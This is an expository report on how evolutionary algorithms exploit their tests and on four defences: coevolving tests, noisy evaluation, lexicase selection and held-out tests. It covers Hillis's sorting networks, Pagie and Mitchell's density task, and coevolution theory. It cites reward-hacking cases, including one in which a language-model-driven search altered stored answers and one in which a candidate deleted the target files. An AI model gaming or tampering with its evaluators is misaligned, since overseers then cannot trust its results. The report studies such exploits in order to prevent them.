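# Defences against exploitation in evolutionary search: evolving test cases, noisy evaluation, lexicase selection and held-out tests

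## How evolutionary search exploits its tests, and four ways to prevent it

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer procedure that scores a collection of candidate solutions to a problem, drops the ones that score badly, makes altered copies of the others and repeats. Engineers have used such algorithms to design lenses, robot controllers, electronic circuits and computer programs. The results quite often include candidates that score very well but do not do the job. Since 1990 researchers have tried four main defences: test cases that evolve alongside the solutions, randomised or noisy evaluation, a method called lexicase selection for choosing which candidates to copy, and held-out tests that are not used during the search.

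### The evolutionary loop

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, includes the example of an engineer who wants a controller for a legged robot. The algorithm starts with a *population* of, say, 100 controllers with random settings. It runs each one in a simulator and scores it by how far the robot walks before falling. The *fitness function* is the procedure that assigns this score. *Selection* then picks parents for the next generation, favouring high scores, for example by keeping the better half. *Variation* produces children through crossover, which combines part of one parent's settings with part of another's, and mutation, which changes a few settings at random. The children form the new population and the loop runs again. *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*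 (Hillis, 1990) describes routine runs of a million candidates over tens of thousands of generations, or more than ten billion scorings.

The designer's intention does not appear anywhere in this loop. Write *s*(*c*) for the score of a candidate *c*, and *v*(*c*) for what *c* is worth to the designer. The choice of parents depends only on *s*(*c*), so two candidates with equal scores are equally likely to have offspring even if one is useless. An *exploit* is a candidate, or a feature of one, that scores well without doing what the designer intended, so *s* is high and *v* is low. The same gap exists in language model training. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the measured reward. They add that the two tend to agree early in training and diverge under strong optimisation.

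Evolutionary search exploits a test when random variation finds an unintended route to a high score more easily than the intended one. Karl Sims, who bred simulated creatures in the early 1990s, scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Toppling was easier to evolve than walking because it needs only a tall, stiff body rather than coordinated limbs. The creatures grew tall and fell over, some with a somersault that kept up their speed. Sims had to let them settle from their initial stance before scoring began. Breeding itself is not to blame, since Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way* that reinforcement learning, which works quite differently by improving behaviour through trial and error, later produced closely related body shapes.

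Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions to an open call, so their collection shows that exploits occur in many kinds of task, but not how often. The published record may understate their frequency, because an experimenter who finds an exploit usually fixes the set-up and publishes the run that worked.

### Three places where an exploit can sit

A fitness function usually tests each candidate on many *test cases*, each a single input or situation, and uses an *answer key* (which software engineers call an oracle) to judge whether each output is right. The test cases, answer key, simulator and scoring code together make up the *evaluator*. An exploit can depend on which test cases the designer included, on a fault in the rest of the evaluator, or on something the designer wanted but did not specify.

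A *test gap* is the mildest of these, because every individual score is correct. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. They reshuffled the edibility of each object every generation so that the networks could not inherit the answers. Yet some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could eat correctly by reversing whatever action had last brought it a reward. That rule fails on any sequence that doesn't alternate, but the tests contained no such sequences. Presenting the items in random order removed the exploit.

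An *evaluator fault* makes the scores themselves wrong. In one project on automatic program repair, the fitness function compared each program's output with the ideal output, stored in text files on the same machine. After several generations, many programs that were clearly still broken suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave every candidate full marks when the files were missing. Extra test cases would not have helped, because they would have returned perfect scores too. Dharna and colleagues report a similar case from a program search driven by a language model, in which a candidate altered the stored answer in memory.

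Simulators have the same kind of fault. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect solutions suspiciously early. These solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

With an *omitted objective*, the evaluator works and the tests are adequate for what they measure, but a requirement is missing. Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that beat designs earlier work had proposed as probably optimal by a factor of two. It met the formal specification in full, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had thought to specify that the lenses must be a practical size to make, so the design could not fail on any test input.

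Some cases are hard to classify. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried the repair program GenProg on a faulty sorting routine, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a routine that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. The designers may have omitted an objective ("return the numbers you were given"), or the answer key may have been wrong. Dharna and colleagues, who use a two-way split between flawed rewards and under-constrained environments, have the same difficulty and settle some cases by asking what the researchers changed to stop the behaviour. That approach works fairly well here too. If different inputs would expose the exploit, it is a test gap. If the fix is to correct the scoring code, the answer key or the simulator, it is an evaluator fault. If the fix is to add a requirement that nobody had stated, it is an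 omitted objective. The empty list is an evaluator fault because it passes on every input, and comparing the output with the correctly sorted list would catch it.

Writers on language models draw similar distinctions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of such models fail, separates exploitation of the visible tests, manipulation of the environment the tests run in, and neglect of unmeasured qualities. It adds a category for scores that come from a trained model.

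### What random sampling misses

The obvious answer to a test gap is more tests, drawn at random. Suppose a candidate program goes wrong on 1 input in 1,000 and the designer tries it on 100 random inputs. Each input misses the flaw with probability 0.999, so all 100 miss it with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

The flaw escapes about nine times in ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the designer needs about 3,000 tests, the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05. Testing a population of 1,000 over 1,000 generations would then take three billion runs, and a flaw ten times rarer would take ten times as many.

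If anything, the 90% figure understates how often sampling misses a flaw, because it assumes that the flaw is unrelated to the choice of tests, and selection makes that assumption false. If every generation is tested on the same 100 inputs, selection penalises only the flaws those inputs reveal, so after many generations the surviving flaws are disproportionately ones the sample cannot show. Drawing 100 fresh inputs each generation avoids this, though a flaw that affects 1 in 1,000 inputs still has a 37% chance of going undetected for ten generations. Even a detected flaw may survive, because one failure in 100 lowers an average score by only one percentage point, and a candidate can make that up by doing slightly better on other tests.

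Charles Ofria ran into both problems while studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. To stop their replication rate from improving, Ofria had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant in an isolated test environment and remove it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and selection had favoured organisms that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped but didn't solve the problem, because organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performs them on half of its runs has an even chance of passing a single test. Ten independent tests would have cut that chance to about 1 in 1,000, but Ofria instead tracked replication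 rates down each line of descent.

An evolutionary system can also search for its tests instead of sampling them. The search starts from inputs on which candidates failed or nearly failed, and tries similar ones next. This helps when failures cluster, so that inputs near a bad one are more likely than average to be bad too. If a program fails on one isolated input and shows no sign of trouble on nearby ones, search does no better than random sampling.

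### Four defences

Most practitioners start without any of the four defences. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes how experimenters usually choose an intuitive fitness function, get an absurd result and patch the function, which may allow a different exploit. This happened to William Punch and a group of physicists when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first result put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Patching has since become partly automatic. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) presents a loop that uses exploits by AI agents to guide repairs to the scoring program and checks that honest solutions can still pass. The four defences, unlike patches, are meant to work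 before anyone has noticed an exploit.

*Coevolution* is evolution in which a solution's score depends on another evolving population, here a population of test cases that score by making solutions fail. Hillis turned to the idea after finding that most random tests soon became too easy to tell candidates apart. He called the solutions *hosts* and the test cases *parasites*. The method is meant to address test gaps. It doesn't stop a candidate that corrupts the scoring code, since that candidate passes whatever test evolves. It can also worsen the effect of a faulty answer key, because an input on which the key marks correct solutions wrong scores highly as a parasite.

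Coevolution can also lead to *cycling*, or Red Queen dynamics, in which solutions and tests repeatedly pass through the same states without lasting progress. In *disengagement*, the subject of *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), one population beats the other so completely that all scores are equal and selection has no differences to act on. The designer must also choose a *solution concept*, the rule that defines which candidates count as solutions, because the candidate with the best average score against the tests may not have the best worst-case score.

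Randomised or noisy evaluation varies conditions between trials, such as the order of the items, the starting position or the sensor readings. It can close test gaps that rest on an accidental regularity, as it did with the food and the poison, and it can disrupt exploits that work only when a simulator is in one exact state. It would not have prevented the deletion of the target files. Noise can also let a weak candidate score well by drawing easy conditions.

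*Lexicase selection* chooses each parent by filtering the population on one test case at a time, in random order, without averaging scores. Failing a rare case can therefore eliminate a candidate, however high its average. This makes fuller use of the existing tests, but it does not add missing ones, and it relies entirely on the expected answers being correct. It could select for an omitted objective only after somebody had noticed the omission and added a test case for it. Researchers often combine lexicase selection with *down-sampling*, which scores each generation on a random subset of the test cases to save computation.

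*Held-out tests* are tests that the designer withholds from the search and uses only to check its results. The problems they can detect depend on how different they are from the tests used in the search. New inputs may reveal a test gap, but an evaluator fault shows up only if the check runs on separate scoring code, a separate answer key or real hardware. An omitted objective goes undetected unless whoever wrote the held-out tests thought of it. Not everyone uses held-out tests, and Lehman remarks that in evolutionary robotics the training situations are sometimes also the test.

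These methods are closely related to two used on neural networks. *Adversarial training* searches for inputs that a network currently fails on and trains the network on them. *Red-teaming* is a deliberate search, by people or models, for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. Adversarial training feeds each new failure back into the system, much as coevolution does, whereas red-teaming by itself only finds failures, which developers then have to fix.

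## Controlled experiments with evolving test cases

An experiment on evolving test cases needs a problem where the search runs only a few tests per candidate but the experimenter can check the final result much more thoroughly. W. Daniel Hillis, then at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, chose the design of sorting networks, where this final check can be complete.

### Sorting networks and the zero-one principle

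A *sorting network* sorts a fixed number of values with a fixed sequence of comparisons. The values travel along parallel wires. Each *comparator* joins two wires and sends the smaller value along the upper one and the larger value along the lower one. The choice of wires never depends on the values, so engineers can build the network directly as a circuit. *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level* (Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) reports that the GNU C library also switches to ready-made sorting networks when it has only a few items to sort. Every comparator adds time or hardware, so designers want as few as possible.

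Sorting four values takes at least five comparators. The table below follows the numbers 4, 2, 3, 1 through a five-comparator network from Dobbelaere's online list of records, *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*. The right-hand column shows the same run with 0 in place of 1 and 2, and 1 in place of 3 and 4.

| Comparator | Numbers on wires 1 to 4 | The same run in 0s and 1s |
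|---|---|---|
| (input) | 4 2 3 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| wires 1 and 3 | 3 2 4 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| wires 2 and 4 | 3 1 4 2 | 1 0 1 0 |
| wires 1 and 2 | 1 3 4 2 | 0 1 1 0 |
| wires 3 and 4 | 1 3 2 4 | 0 1 0 1 |
| wires 2 and 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 0 0 1 1 |

The two columns agree at every step because a comparator responds only to which value is larger. This is why a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will also sort every sequence of numbers, a result called the *zero-one principle*. If a network fails on some numbers, a larger value *x* comes out above a smaller value *y*. If we then replace every number that is at least *x* with 1 and every other number with 0, the 0s and 1s end up where the numbers did, so a 1 comes out above a 0 and the network fails on that binary sequence too.

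For 16 inputs, this reduces a complete test from about 21 trillion orderings to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 binary sequences. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp cite a proof that confirming an arbitrary network requires nearly all of these sequences.

The four-wire network also gives a small example of a test gap. Without its last comparator it still sorts 14 of the 16 binary sequences, failing only on 1010 and 0101, so it would score 87.5%. Larger networks can fail much more rarely. In October 2026 an AI research agent looked for a 31-input network with fewer than the record 180 comparators. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that the agent found one with 179 that sorted all but one of about 2.1 billion binary inputs. A million random tests would have missed that failure more than 99.9% of the time, but it was found by checking every input, so the record stood. Any search that favours small networks risks accepting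 near misses like this, because allowing even one wrong case greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, as the online reference Wolfram Science notes.

Sorting networks allow few of the other kinds of exploit. A comparator can only swap values, so no network can return an empty list as GenProg's repaired program did, and it is easy to check whether the output is in order. If evolution produces a network that scores well but doesn't sort, the cause is almost certainly the choice of test cases.

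### Hillis's hosts and parasites

Hillis concentrated on networks with 16 inputs, for which past predictions of the minimum number of comparators had failed. In 1962 Bose and Nelson gave a general construction that used 65 comparators for 16 inputs and conjectured that this was the minimum. Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, found a network with 63 in 1964. Shapiro reached 62 in 1969, and later that year Green designed one with 60.

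To find a small network, Hillis searched among short sequences of comparators for the ones that sorted best, rather than shortening networks that already worked, because almost any mutation breaks a working network. Each candidate carried two versions of its design, like an organism with paired chromosomes. The network contained a comparator once where the versions agreed and both comparators where they differed. Networks could therefore have 60 to 120 comparators, and a candidate could keep spares while its design was improving. Hillis set the minimum at 60 to match Green's network, so the search could have equalled the record but not broken it.

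In the runs without parasites, 65,536 candidates occupied a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges joined. Each candidate's score was the percentage of test inputs it sorted correctly, which can be estimated from a random sample. For up to 5,000 generations, the better half of the population bred with mates from nearby on the grid. Typically one good design, or a few equally good ones, appeared early and spread until each dominated its own region. Crosses between regions produced networks that didn't work, and progress usually stopped at that stage. The best network had 65 comparators, the same number as the 1962 construction.

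Hillis blamed the poor result partly on the random tests, which had become too easy, and partly on the population getting stuck on designs that had to get worse before they could get better.

To fix this, Hillis added a second population to the same grid. Each *parasite* was a group of 10 to 20 test cases that met only the network at its own grid site. The network's score depended on how many of those tests it passed, and the parasite's score was the number the network failed. Parasites bred and mutated in the same way as the networks. When a flawed design spread, test cases that exposed its flaw scored well and spread too, which lowered the design's score and gave rarer designs a chance. Hillis describes successive waves of epidemic and immunity, with no sign of the population getting stuck even after tens of thousands of generations.

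The parasites also greatly reduced the computation needed. Running the complete test on all 65,536 networks would take about 4.3 billion sorts per generation, whereas running 10 to 20 tests on each takes between 0.7 and 1.3 million.

The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 comparators. That is four fewer than without parasites, and better than Batcher's and Shapiro's designs, but one more than Green's. (Later writers, among them the computer scientists Cartlidge and Bullock, give 64 for the runs without parasites. Hillis's own table and text both have 65.)

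Green's 60-comparator network still seems to be the smallest known for 16 inputs. Dobbelaere's list had nothing smaller in April 2025, and it gave a proven lower bound of 57 comparators. In August 2026 the open-problem page *Optimal sorting networks* recorded exact minimum sizes only for networks of up to 12 inputs, so a smaller 16-input network remains possible. Computer search has matched Green's size with Dobbelaere's 60-comparator network, whose last three layers are identical to Green's.

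Hillis called the results preliminary, and the paper supports a weaker conclusion than its fame might suggest. The figures 65 and 61 are each the best result from an unreported number of runs, so some of the difference could be luck. The runs with parasites also lasted longer, but this probably matters less, because the runs without them tended to stall after a few hundred generations.

Hillis started every candidate with the same 32 comparators that begin most of the smallest known 16-input networks, so evolution had to find only the other 29 in the 61-comparator network. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, since the populations without parasites began in the same way, but it does make the result less impressive as automatic design.

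The most important gap in Hillis's paper is that it does not compare evolving test cases with test cases varied in other ways. Hillis tried varying the tests over time, varying them across the grid, and letting them evolve, but the paper describes only the evolving tests, which had given "the most interesting results". Readers therefore cannot tell whether the tests had to evolve or whether any steady supply of new ones would have worked as well.

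### Evolving tests against fresh random tests

Pagie and Mitchell made that comparison in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* (2002). They used the *density classification task*, in which a very simple machine must decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 0s or 1s.

The machine is a *cellular automaton*, here a ring of 149 cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of the three cells on either side. All the cells follow the same rule, a table with 128 entries, one for each possible pattern of seven cells. The string to classify supplies the starting values. Within 320 steps, the whole ring should turn to 1s if 1s were in the majority at the start, and otherwise to 0s. If the ring doesn't settle on a single value, the answer counts as wrong. The task is difficult because each cell's update uses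 only seven of the 149 values, so the ring has to combine local information into a global answer. Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no such rule is right on every string of every length. The best rule that Pagie and Mitchell knew of classified 86% of random 149-bit strings correctly.

Evolution tends to find strategies for this task in a fixed order. *Default* rules come first. They always give the same answer and are right about half the time. *Block-expanding* rules come next. For example, a rule might turn the ring to 0s unless the string contains a solid block of about seven or more 1s, which then grows to fill the ring. Long blocks of 1s are more common in strings with many 1s, so this shortcut gives the right answer for 55% to 72% of random strings without doing anything like counting. *Particle* rules follow on some runs. In these, larger patterns form on the ring, and their interactions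 determine the answer. They score 72% or more.

The block-expanding shortcut fits this report's definition of an exploit fairly well, because it earns a good score from a feature that only tends to accompany the right answer. Pagie and Mitchell wanted to know how often a search would get past it.

They placed one rule and one test string at each site of a 30-by-30 grid. Each rule was scored on nine strings, the one at its own site and the eight around it. In the standard version, a fixed random procedure generated new strings every generation. In the coevolutionary version, the strings evolved. Everything else was the same, including the number of tests, and each version had 100 runs of 5,000 generations. In a third version, only the density of each string (its proportion of 1s) evolved. The program made a new random string of that density every generation, so no particular arrangement of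 bits could persist.

All 300 runs found block-expanding rules. The number that went on to find particle rules differed enormously:

| Test strings | Runs with a particle rule, out of 100 | Average score of the best particle rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random strings | 2 | – |
| Evolving densities, random arrangement | 23 | 0.80 |
| Fully evolving strings | 86 | 0.76 |

Both main versions of the search used new strings throughout, so variety alone cannot explain the success of the evolving strings. Hillis's paper lacked this evidence. The differences over 100 runs are far too large to be due to chance.

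Pagie and Mitchell's explanation is that the evolving strings came to contain *deceptive blocks*. For example, the right answer for a string with 37 1s and 112 0s is 0, and a block-expanding rule will normally get it right because the 1s are scattered. Only about one in 250 random strings of this density has seven 1s side by side. But if mutation and selection bring seven together, the block grows, the ring turns to 1s, and the rule gets a string wrong that should have been easy.

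The scoring of the test strings encouraged this. A string scored zero if the rule at its site classified it correctly. Otherwise, its score was the distance of its density from one half, so an almost evenly balanced string scored very little for causing a mistake and a lopsided one scored much more. Without a provision like this, the strings could drift towards an even balance, where every rule has trouble. In effect, the scheme rewarded strings that should be easy for a genuine strategy but were hard for the current rules.

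Pagie and Mitchell tracked one run in detail, counting a block as deceptive if it had less than a 1% chance of occurring in a random string of the same density. While block-expanding rules led the population, far more strings contained deceptive blocks than chance would predict. A block-expanding rule scores badly when surrounded by such strings, so a rule that works in some other way can outcompete it.

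The version with evolving densities tests this account because deceptive blocks cannot evolve in it. Success fell from 86 runs to 23, which is consistent with the account, but it did not fall to 2, so deceptive blocks cannot be the whole explanation. The remaining successes may be partly due to the strings becoming harder as the rules improved. In a typical run, the densities shifted as the rules got better and ended up around 0.48 and 0.55, where classification is hard. Pagie and Mitchell also found that fully evolving strings kept several strategies alive in the population at once, whereas under random strings the first good rule took over. They leave open whether this variety helped or was just a by-product.

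### What the evolving strings cost

Evolving the full strings produced particle rules more often, but the rules were slightly worse. The best ones averaged 0.76 on random strings, compared with 0.80 when only the densities evolved. After particle rules appeared, the strings kept adapting to exploit the weaknesses of those rules, and the rules adapted to unusual strings that almost never occur at random.

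Pagie and Mitchell looked for direct signs of this in the run they had tracked. They took the strings present at regular intervals, made random strings of the same densities, and compared the population's accuracy on the two sets. From the arrival of block-expanding rules until the end of the run, the rules did worse on the evolved strings than on the random ones. They also tested five good particle rules from the final generation on strings from the whole run. These rules did better on strings from the block-expanding period than on random ones, apparently because they had come to use deceptive blocks as a clue. On strings from the later particle period they did worse than on random ones, and by a larger margin than the rules of that period had. This is detailed evidence of specialisation, though from a single run.

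The two averages need careful comparison because they cover only the runs that found a particle rule, 86 when the strings evolved fully and 23 when only their densities evolved. In the second case, only the luckiest runs may have succeeded. The averages still suggest that the better choice depends on the number of runs. With only one run, evolving the strings fully is better because it finds a particle rule 86% of the time instead of 23%. With ten runs, evolving only the densities has about a 93% chance of producing at least one particle rule, and that rule will probably be a little more general.

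The comparison may also have been unfair to the random tests. The standard search drew its strings from a uniform distribution of densities, in which a string with 10% 1s is as likely as one with 50%. In the final measurement, each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, which gives a binomial distribution of densities concentrated around one half. For 149 bits, about 95% of these strings have densities between 0.42 and 0.58, compared with only about 16% of the uniform training strings. Most of the random tests were therefore much easier than the final ones, and a block-expanding rule could do very well on them.

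So the 2% success rate is partly a result of choosing easy tests. Other researchers had reported rates between 0% and 40% on this task with various evolutionary and coevolutionary methods, and two groups had done much better by using far more computing. Random strings from the binomial distribution would have matched the final measurement, but early rules do hardly better than guessing on them, so selection has little basis for choosing between rules. Pagie and Mitchell didn't include a version in which random strings start easy and become harder on a fixed schedule, which would have been a stronger comparison.

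Their version with evolving densities partly fills the gap. Its strings had randomly arranged bits, and their densities moved towards the hard middle range without intervention, so most of the mismatch had gone by late in a run. It still found particle rules in only 23 runs. The mismatch may explain much of the difference between 2 and 23, but it does not explain well the difference between 23 and 86, where the change was whether particular arrangements of bits could evolve.

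### What the grid contributes

Hillis, Pagie and Mitchell all put their two populations on a grid, and the layout might have contributed to their results. *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, a master's thesis by Williams (2004) that Mitchell supervised, isolates one part of the layout's effect.

Williams used a different task, evolving a mathematical formula to match a target surface that is close to 0 in the middle and rises towards 2 at the corners. The candidates combined two variables and random constants by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A test case was one of 676 points on the surface. A formula counted as correct if it came within 0.01 of the target at every point, and a run succeeded if a correct formula appeared and stayed in the population for 50 generations. The grid held 2,500 formulas, and each method had 50 runs of up to 500 generations. The methods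 differed in which tests determined a formula's score:

| Tests used to score each formula | Tests per formula per generation | Successful runs, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving tests at its own and neighbouring sites | 9 | 39 |
| Every evolving test on the grid | 2,500 | 26 |
| Fresh random points | 9 | 7 |
| All points, with more credit for points that few formulas get right | 676 | 6 |
| All points, weighted equally | 676 | 0 |

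The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where a search that scored every formula on all 676 points never succeeded, even though it had no test gap and used 75 times as many tests per formula as the best method. In the example runs that Williams plotted, the leading formulas soon took over the population and then improved only in small steps. A success rate for evolving tests can therefore reflect two different effects. On the density task, they broke up a shortcut that the random tests had let through, while here, with no gap to close, they made the search itself more effective.

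Williams tested whether evolving tests help by preserving variety. The method that gives more credit for rarely solved points kept the population nearly as varied as evolving tests did, but it succeeded in only 6 runs, so variety alone was evidently not enough.

The top two rows show the effect of the layout. In both, the tests evolved, and each test earned its score from the formula at its own site. The only difference is that in the second row each formula was evaluated on every test on the grid instead of the nearest nine. The number of successful runs fell from 39 to 26, a drop that chance alone would produce about one time in a hundred. In the run that Williams plotted with grid-wide testing, the test cases clustered in the difficult centre of the surface, but small groups kept moving back out towards the edges. Williams takes this as a sign that the formulas kept losing accuracy on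 points they had already learned, a mild form of cycling. With local testing, each test could adapt to the specific weakness of the formulas around it.

The size of evolving tests' advantage over random ones on this task is less certain. Williams was repeating an earlier experiment by Pagie and the biologist Paulien Hogeweg, which found no real difference, with evolving tests succeeding in 9 runs out of 20 and random tests in 7. Williams traced the better result for evolving tests to their starting positions, which were scattered at random, whereas Pagie and Hogeweg had started them all at a single point. With the original starting point, Williams's success rate fell back to about the earlier level. But the drop in the success rate of random tests, from 35% to 14%, remained unexplained even after Pagie helped to go through the details of the algorithm. Evolving tests still did better than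 random ones in Williams's own runs from either starting arrangement, but the size of their lead clearly depends on details that seem minor.

Williams's comparison also kept most of the grid in place, because formulas competed and mated only with their neighbours under every method. In other work, summarised by Pagie and Mitchell, Pagie and Hogeweg continually mixed up the positions of the rules and strings on the density task, so that neighbours no longer stayed together. The populations then cycled. Strings with mostly 0s gave way to strings with mostly 1s and back again, while the rules switched between always answering 0 and always answering 1. When rules and strings stayed where they were, different regions held different strategies, the cycling died out and good rules evolved. Hillis's parasites met only the network at their own site, so the grid may also have contributed to the 61-comparator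 result, and Hillis reported no runs without a grid.

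## Theory and toy models: when evolving tests work and when they fail

In the experiments with evolving tests, details such as the tests' starting positions or the grid layout changed the results a great deal. Researchers have tried to explain such effects by studying problems simple enough to analyse mathematically, or to simulate with a known right answer.

### What counts as the best solution

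Write *g*(*s*, *t*) for the outcome when solution *s* meets test *t*. The outcome may be a pass or a fail, written as 1 or 0, or it may be a graded score. The designer can compute *g* for any one pair but can't afford to compute it for every pair, so the search has to work from a small selection of tests. The designer also needs a solution concept, because a table of outcomes doesn't by itself identify a winner. Here are four solutions with scores out of 10 on three tests:

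| Solution | *t*₁ | *t*₂ | *t*₃ | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7.0 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4.7 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |

A has the best average. B has the best worst case, which makes it the *maximin* solution. Under *Pareto dominance*, one solution beats another only if it scores at least as well on every test and higher on at least one. B dominates D. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so they form the *Pareto front*. C is on the front despite its low average because it scores much higher than any other solution on *t*₃.

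The choice matters more when tests evolve, because successful tests multiply. If two more copies of *t*₃ join the table, C's average rises to 6.4 and A's falls to 4.6, so C now has the best average even though no solution has changed. Extra copies don't affect the maximin solution or the Pareto front, but those concepts have other weaknesses. When outcomes are pass or fail, every solution that fails a test has a worst case of 0, so maximin can't separate promising candidates from hopeless ones early in a search. A Pareto front can grow to include most of the population, because a solution needs only one unusual success to stay on it.

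### A few tests that can stand in for all of them

In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003), de Jong and Pollack proved that a fairly small number of tests is enough to compare the search's current solutions correctly if the designer uses Pareto dominance.

A test *distinguishes* one solution from another if the first scores higher on it. A set of tests is a *complete evaluation set* for the current solutions if it makes every distinction between them that any possible test would make. In the table, *t*₁ and *t*₃ form a complete set. Together they make 11 of the 12 conceivable distinctions, and no test makes the twelfth, D ahead of B. Dropping *t*₂ therefore leaves every dominance relation unchanged, but it changes the averages so that A and C tie at 5.5.

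A set of *n* solutions has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, and one test per pair is always enough. For 100 sorting networks with 16 inputs, at most 9,900 well-chosen tests could replace all 65,536.

De Jong and Pollack also suppose that a solution's quality depends on underlying objectives, which the designer may be unable to measure or even list. They require that, under *g*, one solution scores higher than another on some possible test if and only if it is better on some underlying objective. Dominance on a complete evaluation set is then identical to dominance on the underlying objectives.

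To prove this, suppose that *a* dominates *b* on the complete set, yet *b* is better on some objective. By the requirement, *b* scores higher than *a* on some possible test. The complete set must then also contain a test on which *b* scores higher, which contradicts the assumption that *a* does at least as well on every test in the set. The other steps of the proof use the same idea.

The theorem guarantees that a small set exists but doesn't identify it. De Jong and Pollack search for one by rewarding tests for distinguishing between solutions, rather than for making them fail. A search that can generate every possible test, and that keeps any test making a new distinction, will eventually complete the set. In practice the search only approximates the set, because the solutions keep changing while it runs.

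### An archive that cannot lose ground

When new solutions replace old ones, some tests no longer distinguish between the solutions that remain. *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (de Jong, 2004) shows that discarding these tests can undo earlier progress. Suppose the only stored solution passes test 1 and fails test 2, and the search discards test 1 as uninformative. A new solution that passes test 2 but fails test 1 will then replace the old one, because it does better on the only remaining test, and the ability to pass test 1 is lost.

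Also storing some of the runners-up only delays the loss. De Jong considers an archive with several layers, where the second layer holds the solutions that would form the front if the first were removed, and so on. For any fixed number of layers, de Jong constructs a sequence of arrivals that pushes out every solution that passes some early test.

De Jong's own archive keeps every test it admits and removes a solution only when another solution dominates it. It admits a new solution if no stored solution dominates it or matches its results on every stored test. It admits new tests when they are needed to show that a new solution qualifies.

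For pass-or-fail tests, de Jong proves that this archive can only improve. If a single stored solution passes a group of stored tests, then at any later time a single stored solution will pass that whole group, because any solution that replaces another does at least as well on every stored test, and stored tests are never removed. Each change to the archive also adds a group of tests that no single solution could pass before. If there are finitely many possible solutions and tests, and the search can generate all of them, the archive eventually reaches the true Pareto front over all tests.

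Earlier guarantees were narrower. An algorithm by Christopher Rosin alternates between looking for a solution that beats every stored test and looking for a test that beats every stored solution. It stalls if no single solution can pass all the stored tests. De Jong's archive avoids this problem but needs more storage and computing time, because its list of tests grows for as long as the search finds useful ones.

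### How long the search takes

A search that is guaranteed to succeed eventually may still take too long to be useful. Researchers use *runtime analysis* to prove how the expected number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. *Polynomial* growth follows a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, and is often manageable. *Exponential* growth makes even moderately large problems impractical to solve.

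Lehre (2024), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation of a Bilinear Function*, proved results of both kinds for one coevolutionary algorithm. Solutions and tests are strings of *n* bits, and only the number of 1s in each matters. If the solution has *X* 1s and the test has *Y*, then

*g* = *Y*(*X* − *βn*) − *αnX*,

where *α* and *β* are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. When *X* is above *βn*, the most damaging test has no 1s, and the solution would do better with fewer of them. When *X* is below *βn*, the most damaging test is all 1s, and the solution would do better with more. The best worst case is therefore at *X* = *βn*.

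The algorithm repeatedly draws two solution–test pairs at random. It copies the first pair if the first test is at least as hard for the first solution as the second test is, and the first solution does at least as well on the first test as the second solution does. Otherwise it copies the second pair. It then mutates the copy by flipping a few bits at random.

For instances with *α* above 0.8 and a small *β*, Lehre proved that this algorithm gets close to the optimum in polynomial time, on the order of *λ*³*n* steps for populations of size *λ*. The proof requires *λ* to be at least 2,000 times the natural logarithm of *n* and mutation to flip fewer than about 0.012 bits per string on average. For strings of 1,000 bits, that means a population of about 13,800 and a bound of more than 10¹⁵ steps, so the result is useful for understanding how running time grows but not for estimating it. In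 Lehre's own trials, which go beyond the proof, the algorithm found the exact optimum for any *α* and *β* with suitable settings.

The negative result is much more general. If mutation flips more than about 0.69 bits per string on average (the natural logarithm of 2), the same algorithm almost certainly needs exponential time on every problem that doesn't have an enormous number of optimal answers. Selection copies a string fewer than two times per generation on average. Above this mutation rate, fewer than half of the copies escape mutation, so a good string leaves fewer than one intact copy on average and tends to disappear. The usual default of one flip per string in ordinary evolutionary algorithms is above the threshold. Algorithms with stronger selection could tolerate more mutation.

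### The DIAGONAL problem

*Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (Lehre and Lin, 2024) analyses *DIAGONAL*, a pass-or-fail problem intended to resemble Hillis's. A solution passes a test if it has at least as many 1s as the test. The hardest test is all 1s, so only a solution that is all 1s passes it.

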